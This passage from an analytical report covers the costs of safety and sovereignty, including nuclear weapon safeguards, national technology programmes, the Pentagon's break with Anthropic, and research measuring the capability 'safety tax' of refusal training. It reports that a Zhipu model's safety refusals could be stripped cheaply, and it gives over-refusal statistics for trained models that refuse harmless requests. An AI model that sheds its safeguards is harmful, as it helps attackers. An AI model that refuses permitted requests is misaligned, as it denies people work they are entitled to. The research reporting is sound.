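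The command made the change to save on wages, which had little to do with Kennedy's worries. It wanted to employ fewer crews and put them on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. To compensate, the command accepted a real lock by moving the code to higher headquarters, which would send it with the launch order.

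Crews keep the lock secure by changing the codes at the missile sites, which can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Navy went without such a lock for longer. In 1990 the order to fire a Trident missile had to come from outside the submarine, but the crew could launch without an outside code. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, so a missing code was a greater danger to its mission than to that of a silo connected by cable. The Drell panel praised the Navy's other controls but asked whether crews should still be able to launch without an outside code. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review then called for coded controls on the submarines by 1997.

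### Two crashes and a safer explosive

In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland. Each bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over Spanish farmland and Arctic ice. The Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert in 1968. The Pentagon set its numerical limits in March and April of that year, which suggests that Thule hastened them too.

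Ending the flights removed the most dangerous routine, and no accident scattered plutonium from an American weapon between then and 1990. But loaded bombers still stood on runways, where a fire could scatter it. The remedy was insensitive high explosive, which withstands impacts of up to about 1,200 miles an hour, whereas conventional high explosive can detonate at roughly 100. Insensitive explosive has only two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs about 50 percent more explosive by weight and more space to hold it.

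The first weapons with the new explosive entered service in 1979. The Air Force adopted it for its newer bombs, its air-launched cruise missiles and the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles. By 1990 a quarter of the American stockpile had it.

### Why the Navy refused

In 1983 the Navy had to choose an explosive for the W88, a new warhead for its Trident II D5 missile. It wanted each missile to carry eight warheads to the greatest possible range, so that submarines could hide in more of the ocean and still reach their targets. The Drell panel set out what the safer explosive would have cost, and also considered a less explosive propellant for the rocket stage that sits among the warheads:

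| Change | What the Navy would have given up |
|---|---|
| Safer explosive, same range and number of warheads | A modest part of each warhead's power |
| Safer explosive, same power and number | About 10 percent of maximum range |
| Safer explosive, same power and range | One warhead in eight |
| Safer propellant in the third stage | Less than 4 percent of maximum range |

The Navy kept the conventional explosive and the more energetic propellant. Officials judged that the safer explosive would add almost no safety because the missiles were kept at sea or on isolated bases. The Navy's decision therefore doesn't show how much performance it would have given up for a protection it believed in, and the same is true of Canonical's removal of a Spectre layer it thought redundant.

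The Air Force's W87 came from the same period and also armed a multiple-warhead missile, the Peacekeeper. The Peacekeeper was about 71 feet long and stood in a silo, while the Navy's D5 is 44 feet long and had to fit inside a submarine. The same explosive was therefore harder for the Navy to accommodate.

Within each service, the choice of explosive also followed size and weight. Nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit a gun barrel, kept the conventional explosive, while the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile warhead used the safer, insensitive explosive. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the W87 was the only American ballistic missile warhead with the safer explosive, so the Air Force's other ballistic missile warhead, the W78, also lacked it. The W78 went into production in 1979, perhaps too early to use it. Navy carelessness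 about safety would not explain this pattern.

The Air Force also had more to gain, because aircraft crash and burn more often than missiles fall during loading, and the bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule had shown what could follow. Because it gave up less than the Navy would have and got more protection in return, its choice is weak evidence that it valued safety more.

### Who decides what the mission needs

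A 1983 agreement between the Defense and Energy departments required insensitive explosive in new weapons unless operational requirements ruled it out. The armed services had a large part in setting those requirements, so the Navy could use the exception to refuse. Commanders in Europe had no similar way to refuse the locks that Kennedy had ordered.

The Drell panel found the same weakness in the committees that reviewed weapon safety. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups, and most of their members usually reported to that service. The Energy Department official who led a newer safety committee had by law to be a serving military officer, who might damage their career by pressing an objection. The panel wanted civilians to be eligible for that post and independent "red teams" to challenge each design. It also said that in a dispute, those who thought a weapon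 was safe should have to prove it.

Civilian authority mattered even when the penalty was small. An electrical safety system developed in 1972 greatly reduced the chance that a fire or crash would arm a weapon. The panel called it "relatively simple and inexpensive", yet barely half the stockpile had it in 1990. New weapons had priority for funding over improvements to old ones.

One of the weapons without it was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that the Air Force kept on bombers ready for take-off. From 1974, people raised concerns that a fire on the aircraft could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed it after the danger had become public.

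A few weeks earlier, Cheney had defended the Navy's W88 warhead as "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The Drell panel was less sure. It wanted the safer explosive in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft, and saw no technical reason for delay. For Trident, it did not demand a redesign but called for an urgent review of whether to continue with the W88 or use a pause in production to make it safer. It also suggested a cheaper remedy, which was to attach the warheads after lowering the missile into the submarine, so that a dropped missile could not set them off.

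### When the penalty shrank

The end of the Cold War made the Navy's sacrifice smaller. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, concluded that safer missiles and warheads would have only a minor effect on operations, especially if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile. According to the Stanford University News Service, they estimated that safer propellant would shrink the submarines' patrol area by 8 to 13 percent, and that removing one warhead per missile would restore the lost area. They also estimated that redesigned warheads would destroy 10 to 20 percent fewer heavily protected targets.

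By then, the Navy had already built and deployed the missiles. Changing them would cost between $1.8 billion and $5 billion and require nuclear tests, which the United States had suspended in 1992. Ordinary accident losses could hardly justify that expense. If an accident would cost $5 billion in cleanup and lawsuits, a $1.8 billion fix would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of an accident by at least 36 percentage points. Harvey and Michalowski instead argued on political grounds that the public would have tolerated a serious Trident accident at the height of the Cold War, but might now force the government to end the programme.

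No such accident happened, and the Navy kept its warheads. When the Air Force later pushed for a joint warhead that might have used the safer explosive, the Navy had other priorities. It didn't request money for the study in 2013, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Raises Concerns About Navy Hesitancy on Interoperable Warheads* (2014). The government chose to replace the W88's ageing conventional explosive with the same type, which ExchangeMonitor said would cost about $530 million. That decision allowed the government to postpone the Navy's part of the joint project.

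The Navy's next warhead, the W93, will have insensitive explosive (The Washington Times, 2024). This explosive makes warheads bulkier, but that matters less now because each missile carries four or five warheads, which leaves room for larger ones (*Take your pick*, Physics Today, 2020). The programme finished studying its design options in March 2025, and the warhead will probably enter service from the mid-2030s (Spivey, *Full ahead for the W93*, 2025). Until then the Navy will depend on the W88 and the older W76, which together make up about two thirds of all deployed American warheads (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2023).

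The Air Force is replacing the W78 with the W87-1, which will also use the safer explosive. GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that safety and security features beyond the minimum would add $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, or 11 to 12 percent, to the programme's cost. The Air Force can meet such a penalty with a larger budget. The Navy's old penalty was in space and weight, and more money couldn't provide either in an existing submarine. That penalty would return if the Navy went back to eight warheads per missile.

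## National and regional programmes for technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state or organization to run its technology without a foreign supplier's consent. The United States could put locks on its nuclear weapons because its own laboratories designed them, but most governments have far less power over their computers, which depend on foreign chips, software and cloud services. Europe, China and Russia have spent heavily on technological sovereignty, but the companies and officials who have to use domestic products have often preferred imports.

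### What sovereignty buys

A foreign supplier has to obey its own government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Foreign intelligence services may also collect data in secret, as Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA showed in 2013.

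A supplier or its government can also cut off the service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, notes that most software running on foreign clouds also comes from outside Europe, so state systems are at risk if access ends.

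Customers who can't easily leave may also have to pay whatever the supplier asks. A witness at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale complained of bundled products, charges for leaving and unjustified price rises. A summary on cyriellechatelain.fr of a French parliamentary inquiry puts spending on software from outside Europe at €1.5 billion a year, and estimates that €1 billion of it could already be spent on substitutes.

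Protection from these dangers normally costs money, although escaping price pressure can save it. Few products protect against all of them. For example, a French company that runs a cloud with American software may be able to refuse an American court order but still need American updates.

### Galileo and the free alternative

The US military operates GPS, the satellite navigation system, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Europe could have relied on GPS for free if it had accepted American control of the system. Instead, the European Union built its own system, Galileo, which by 2020 had cost about €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimates.

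The EU had expected private companies to pay for much of Galileo, its satellite navigation network. Negotiations with them collapsed in 2007, largely because the companies didn't want to bear the risk of competing with the free American GPS signal. European governments then took over the whole cost.

Taxpayers, rather than users, bore almost all of this penalty. Most phones combine Galileo with GPS, which makes their position readings more accurate. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones relied on the other systems.

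Russia stopped launching rockets from Europe's spaceport in 2022, and Europe's new rocket, Ariane 6, was about four years late, so the EU launched four Galileo satellites on American rockets from SpaceX in 2024. It returned to a European rocket in December 2025, once Ariane 6 was flying, even though European governments had agreed to support the rocket with up to €340 million a year. These choices show that the EU would accept a higher price for sovereignty but not a long delay.

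### Chips and AI gigafactories

Europe's plans for computing are much larger than Galileo. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilize €43 billion in public and private money and to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2025 that the European Commission itself forecast a share of only 11.7 percent. That year the American company Intel cancelled a planned factory in Germany, even though Germany had promised it almost €10 billion.

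In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres for developing and running AI, at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). That is about €4.3 billion each. In 2025 the Commission had planned up to five for €20 billion.

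The plan depends partly on private investors. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, but the applicants hadn't committed any money. The customers who told Digital they were interested in its secure VAX kernel hadn't committed any either. If investors later contribute only in return for guaranteed government business, their investment will mainly reflect what governments are willing to pay.

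The gigafactories would also give Europe only partial control. Europe has no AI chip that competes with Nvidia's best, so the centres will probably run on American processors to avoid a large loss of speed. The EU could decide who used the centres and which laws applied, but the United States could still restrict the supply of replacement chips.

### The price of a sovereign cloud

Cloud companies now sell versions of their services with extra protection from foreign control. In January 2026 Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes it as separate from other AWS regions, with all equipment inside the EU, and intends it for public bodies and highly regulated industries. Europeans run it, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) points out that Amazon in the United States still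 has overall control. It therefore protects customers better against an interruption of service than against American court orders.

tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), by a cloud consultancy, puts the price about 15 percent above that of Amazon's ordinary region in Frankfurt. european.cloud compared three services and found the sovereign version slightly cheaper, a difference it couldn't explain. The cause appears to be a mix-up of currencies. Amazon charges $25.09 a month for a terabyte of storage in Frankfurt, and the comparison lists that price as €25.09. Converting the three Frankfurt prices at tecRacer's exchange rate, about $1.16 to the euro, gives a premium of 14 or 15 percent for each service.

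| Monthly price | Amazon, Frankfurt | Amazon, sovereign | OVHcloud (French) | STACKIT (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of storage | €22 | €25 | €8 | €27 |
| Server with 4 processors and 16 GB of memory | €96 | €111 | €61 | €148 |
| Database with 4 processors and 32 GB of memory | €789 | €905 | €902 | €948 |

The servers aren't identical, so the comparison between companies is rough. Still, OVHcloud is much cheaper than Amazon for two of the three services, which means a European supplier doesn't always cost more.

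The larger penalty may be reduced capability. According to Cloudvisor, a company that sells cloud services, Amazon's sovereign cloud opened with around 90 services, compared with more than 240 in its ordinary European regions. tecRacer also found no servers with AMD processors among the types it checked. A customer whose software relies on a missing service would have to rewrite the software or wait for the service to be added, though one who needs only storage and a database might lose nothing. Agencies that use isolated copies of commercial clouds for classified work face a similar gap.

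### France's rules and France's purchases

France's requirements for certified cloud services go beyond the location of the data centre. Its cybersecurity agency awards the SecNumCloud label to services that meet its security requirements. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the operators must also be beyond the reach of non-EU laws that apply across borders. A law of May 2024 established that the state should keep its sensitive data with trusted providers.

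The label doesn't rule out American technology. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, received it for a cloud that runs on Google's software. S3NS customers keep many of Google's features and get more legal protection than customers who rent directly from Google, but both groups would suffer if Google stopped supplying updates.

The French state buys some of the services it recommends. According to testimony to the Assemblée nationale, it uses labelled services from Outscale and OVHcloud, and in 2024 it brought some outsourced work back in-house. The tax administration runs its own cloud, Nubo, as a deputy noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026).

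Other ministries have been less consistent. In *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d’information civils de l’État* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, found that the state had still not met its ambition for digital sovereignty. According to the summary in AASSDN's *Souveraineté* (2025), it criticized ministries for underusing the clouds the state had built for them, taking separate approaches and depending on American companies. The state also put a project ahead of sovereignty when the alternative was a large and immediate loss of capability. In 2019 it chose Microsoft to host the Health Data Hub, which holds medical data for research, because it thought no French provider could offer the functions it needed.

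One of the auditors told the Assemblée nationale that they had recommended a digital sovereignty strategy with cost estimates. Without these estimates, the government can call sovereignty a priority and still not decide how large a penalty it would accept.

Businesses face the same test when they choose a supplier. In a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research company, 61 percent of 241 technology managers in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local cloud providers. The question didn't mention price, so respondents could agree without committing to pay more. According to an article in the Annales des Mines, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70 percent of the European market, while in 2020 the French providers Outscale, Scaleway and OVHcloud together had about 5 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure.

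Those purchases came before the political alarm of 2025, and they don't prove that customers refused to pay for sovereignty, because some needed services that the French companies didn't offer and others couldn't afford to rewrite their software. But Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed about the same. Most customers were evidently unwilling to accept the whole penalty in money, delay or missing features.

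### A German state leaves Microsoft

The government of Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source software, which anyone can inspect, change and use without a licence fee. By late 2025, almost 80 percent of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to the LibreOffice office suite, according to It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year*.

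The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and a similar amount in later years. heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that the state would also spend €9 million in 2026 to finish the conversion. On those figures, the savings would cover that year's investment in about seven months, and the performance penalty, measured in money, would be negative.

The calculation leaves out staff time. Heise reports that the migration began with problems and criticism. The state has roughly 30,000 workplaces, so the saving is about €500 a year for each. If an hour of an official's time costs €40, losing about 12.5 hours a year, or roughly 15 minutes a week, would cancel the saving. The ministry that announced the savings also chose the new software, which staff in other departments have to use.

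Munich moved to open-source software and later reversed the decision. The city spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux and other open-source programs, and accepted the performance penalty for years. In 2017, under new leadership, its council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of about €50 million, after complaints about compatibility and slow support. Supporters of Linux blamed poor management and politics more than the software.

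### China's orders and its companies' orders

The Chinese government has gone much further than Europe in telling organizations what to buy. In 2022 it issued Document 79, a confidential order for state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that new purchasing rules would phase Intel and AMD processors out of government computers.

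The penalty for AI is easiest to see in Huawei's chips. In 2025 the research company SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of its Ascend 910C chips, with one of Nvidia's best systems:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Trillion calculations a second, per chip | 780 | 2,500 |
| Trillion calculations a second, whole system | 300,000 | 180,000 |
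| Electrical power | 560 kW | 145 kW |

Each Huawei chip was less than a third as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei made up for this by using more than five times as many chips, so its whole system was faster than Nvidia's but used about 2.3 times as much electricity for each calculation. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption is easier to accept there than it would be in much of Europe.

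American export controls caused most of this gap in China, because Nvidia couldn't legally sell its best chips there. Chinese companies could choose between Huawei's chips and the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. On paper, Huawei's 910C could do about five times as many calculations a second as the H20. Chinese companies nevertheless ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. The H20 has fast memory, which helps it run finished models, and it works with the Nvidia software that Chinese engineers already use. Huawei also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

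The experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shows how much a chip's software and reliability matter. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The model's release was months late.

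The Chinese government's own preference is clearest from the times when the United States was willing to sell. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December President Trump allowed exports of the H200, which is much faster than the H20, and Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. In January Chinese customs officials refused to let the chips in, though the government later approved some purchases.

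The companies' orders show that they would have chosen Nvidia. By refusing, the government showed that it was willing to make them accept a penalty, at least for a time. It probably did so partly because it feared another cut-off and wanted to guarantee Huawei customers, and it may also have been bargaining with Washington. The partial approval in January suggests that it was willing to impose the penalty only until the foreign chip was good enough.

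Within China, the penalty falls unevenly. Huawei gains customers, while AI companies face delays, use more electricity and need more of their engineers' time. An AI company with data centres abroad can avoid part of the penalty by renting Nvidia chips there, but a state-owned bank that has to replace its software by 2027 has no similar option.

### Russia's Elbrus processors

Russia began favouring domestic technology before it lost access to foreign suppliers. From 2016, state bodies had to buy software from an official register of Russian products unless they could justify an exception. Russia also had its own processors, including the Elbrus line from the Moscow company MCST.

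In 2021 Sber, Russia's largest bank, tested whether servers with the Elbrus-8C processor, which has eight cores running at 1.3 GHz, could do its work. Sber compared the processor with Intel's Xeon Gold 6230, which has 20 cores at 2.1 GHz. Anton Zhbankov, who presented the results that December, reported that the servers had failed to meet the bank's functional requirements. He complained of too little memory, slow memory, few cores and a low clock speed.

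When Sber rejected Elbrus, it could still buy Intel's processors, and the Russian state owned half of the bank. The rejection is therefore good evidence that even a state-controlled company wouldn't voluntarily accept such a large loss of capability. Sber could judge only the version available then, and MCST could improve later ones.

The invasion of Ukraine two months later removed much of that choice. Intel and AMD suspended sales to Russia. MCST designed the Elbrus chips in Russia, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactured them, and it also stopped supplying them. The most advanced Russian plant used a process more than a decade behind. An organization that had accepted a slower processor for the sake of independence would still have depended on a foreign company.

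In March 2022 President Vladimir Putin banned state bodies from using foreign software in critical infrastructure starting in 2025. Any Russian agency that now runs domestic software is obeying that order as well as adapting to sanctions, so its use of the software is weak evidence of what it would choose. Purchases abroad are better evidence of preference. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that more than half of the chips Russia imported in the first nine months of 2023 came from American and European companies. Buyers were willing to pay smugglers and middlemen rather than use a domestic substitute or go without.

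### American companies and Chinese models

American companies have a freer choice than Chinese ones, and many have chosen the foreign product. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of their Republican chairmen's seven-month investigation into open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numerical values learned in training so that anyone can download, adapt and run the models.

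The chairmen found that companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They had conceded much of this in a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The top American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

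IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed, and spent at least $5,000 on, each of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot has since removed hacking material from a model's training. Cursor's customers learned that its model had a Chinese base only when an outside developer identified it.

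Airbnb reportedly said that Qwen was cheaper and faster than American alternatives, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The companies knew that officials were worried, but no rule barred them from using the models. Their free choice to do so counts against the idea that commercial buyers will pay extra for national control.

The companies may still have considered their own security when they made these choices. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. For many uses, then, the companies could still stop using the models, which is one of the freedoms that sovereignty is supposed to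 provide.

Some of the dangers in the report would remain even if every American company refused Chinese models. Bot Mutiny describes a finding that someone could reduce the refusal rate of a powerful model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. That would help an attacker use the model for hacking, regardless of which model Airbnb chose for customer service. Other dangers, such as hidden flaws in code or national dependence on Beijing, grow as more companies adopt Chinese models. Most of the harm from any one company's adoption would fall on others.

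The chairmen compare the situation with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later provided $5 billion to remove it, so taxpayers paid for much of the removal although the phone companies had kept the savings.

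In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, concludes from such cases that companies will "as always" ignore security in pursuit of lower costs. The evidence is narrower than that. The chairmen chose three companies as illustrations, and their figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository doesn't measure use by American businesses. By 2025, Microsoft had also banned its employees from using DeepSeek's app, which sent data to China, although it offered its cloud customers DeepSeek's open-weight model, which Microsoft could run itself.

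The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. A ban would impose the performance penalty on contractors, whereas a subsidy for American models would spread the burden among taxpayers. If the American models became good enough, contractors would lose little performance under a ban.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

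The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a government rejecting a domestic supplier to gain control. The military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

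At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

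The Pentagon gained mostly legal control. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude or technically enforce its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the restriction on them may have blocked few uses that would have worked. Hegseth was mainly defending the principle that a supplier should not decide how the military fights.

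Nobody has published a measurement of how much capability the Pentagon gave up. Emil Michael, who helped lead the break with Anthropic, told Vincent that users of the Maven system found xAI's Grok far faster than both Claude and ChatGPT. The Pentagon spent months of staff time moving its systems and lost some choice of models. The lasting loss of capability was probably small, because rival companies offered models of similar quality.

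The government also didn't give up Anthropic's technology entirely. The district court noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on Mythos, a more powerful model, in several sensitive areas. If they had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its products, they would hardly have wanted its strongest model.

What the case shows depends on the government's motive. In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On that view, the government accepted part of the performance penalty to punish a critic. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority in the two-to-one decision found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed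 a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth's decision required soldiers and analysts to learn new tools, and contractors to remove Claude from the products they supplied. He had also tried to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. That ban would have burdened contractors without giving the Pentagon any more control over its own systems, and the district court found that he had no legal authority to impose it.

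## What AI developers have paid so far

The Pentagon and Airbnb buy AI models, so their decisions show what customers will give up for control. Developers decide how safe the models are in the first place. Making models safer can reduce their capability, require more computing, slow research or cause delays. Developers have mostly accepted modest penalties so far, and have only planned or promised to accept the largest ones.

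### What refusal training does to reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and often then train it to refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning skill a model loses in that second round of training.

They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried two sets of refusals, DirectRefusal, in which each refusal follows a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, in which it follows a long chain of reasoning. They then tested each version of the model on three sets of reasoning problems and 1,000 new harmful requests.

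| Version of the model | Reasoning problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model better at solving problems but also far more likely to help with harmful requests. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but the model lost about half of its accuracy and reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often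 as the original.

The training took only 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain, on eight Nvidia chips. In Jan Leike's terms, it imposed a tiny development tax but a very large performance tax.

Results from two other models of the same size show that a larger loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee more safety. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The same examples lowered the accuracy of a model called LIMO by 8 points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

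Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain reasoning, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites safety examples to match what the model being trained would produce itself. Models trained on the rewritten examples were about as safe as those trained on the originals, and their average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher with the DirectRefusal set and 21.2 percent higher with the R1-ACT set. The less the examples resembled a model's own output, the more reasoning ability it lost. Much of the tax measured in 2025 therefore came from unsuitable examples rather than from safety itself.

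### Seven methods, seven taxes

By November 2026 there were many ways to train a reasoning model to be safe. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The safety score below averages eight results, which cover both refusing harmful requests and recognizing the danger while reasoning. A few of the averages printed in the paper don't match the individual results, so the table's averages are calculated from those results. The capability score averages five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

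| Training method | Safety score | Capability score | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 73.3 | – |
| Brief training on 100 examples | 62 | 73.1 | −0.2 |
| PPO | 76 | 72.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | 82 | 72.5 | −0.9 |
| TARS | 84 | 72.6 | −0.8 |
| STAR-1 | 87 | 68.7 | −4.6 |
| Alpha-Align | 75 | 64.4 | −9.0 |
| SAVeR² | 94 | 73.8 | +0.5 |

Alpha-Align reduced capability the most, by nine points, yet five methods with smaller losses produced safer models. A large capability loss can therefore reflect a poor choice of method rather than greater safety.

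The tax also depends on the test. Alpha-Align's largest loss was 17 points on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. STAR-1 lost less than 2 points on MMLU but 8.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. PPO gained 5.5 points on HumanEval and lost almost 7 in competition mathematics. A developer that measured only programming could conclude that PPO had a negative tax.

SAVeR² avoids most of the loss by changing how the model learns. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and the step that most improves safety may make reasoning worse. When it would, SAVeR² removes the part of the step that harms reasoning. Suppose a model has only two parameters and reasons better when the first one rises. Safety training would lower the first by 3 and raise the second by 4, a step of length 5. SAVeR² keeps only the second change, a step of length 4. The model keeps its reasoning ability, but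 its safety improves less in that step.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their mathematical guarantee allows for small losses that can accumulate over many steps, and their results include a few losses. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 0.7 points on average, including 6 points on one programming test. Applying the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, lowered its MMLU score from 86.6 to 85.3. The half-point gain in average score in the table depends on a single competition mathematics problem, because SAVeR² solved 21 of the 30 and the original model solved 20. If SAVeR² had solved one fewer, its average would have been slightly below the original model's.

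Differences this small may be noise. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review which found that only 16 percent of 445 articles on AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In their own survey of 373 studies, they treat the safety tax as varying with how researchers train and test a model, not as an unavoidable loss.

Researchers with no customers to lose made all these measurements, so their work estimates the penalty but provides little evidence of whether commercial developers would accept it. It does suggest that those developers have methods available that are easy to adopt and carry small performance penalties. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces capability. The method it proposes mixes synthetic text into a model's pretraining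 data, so it needs no new algorithm, and it appears to affect general capability only marginally.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become less useful even if its mathematics score doesn't drop. For example, an overcautious model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmark tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so they don't measure this loss of usefulness. It recommends testing with harmless requests that look dangerous.

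SAVeR² shows that safety training can impose a large penalty that the usual capability tests don't measure. The 7-billion-parameter version lost less than a point of average capability, but the share of harmless requests it refused across three tests rose from 5 to 48 percent. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples to the training, wrong refusals fell to 22 percent, and the model's score for resisting harmful requests fell from 99 to 96.

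After training on SafeChain, the model wrongly refused only 2 percent of harmless requests, but it scored just 59 for resisting harmful ones. After training on STAR-1, it scored 94 but refused 35 percent of the harmless requests. The test makers choose requests that are likely to confuse a model, so a typical customer would see far fewer wrong refusals. But people who work in medicine, security or law enforcement often ask such questions, and they would bear most of this penalty.

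### Moonshot weakens its own model

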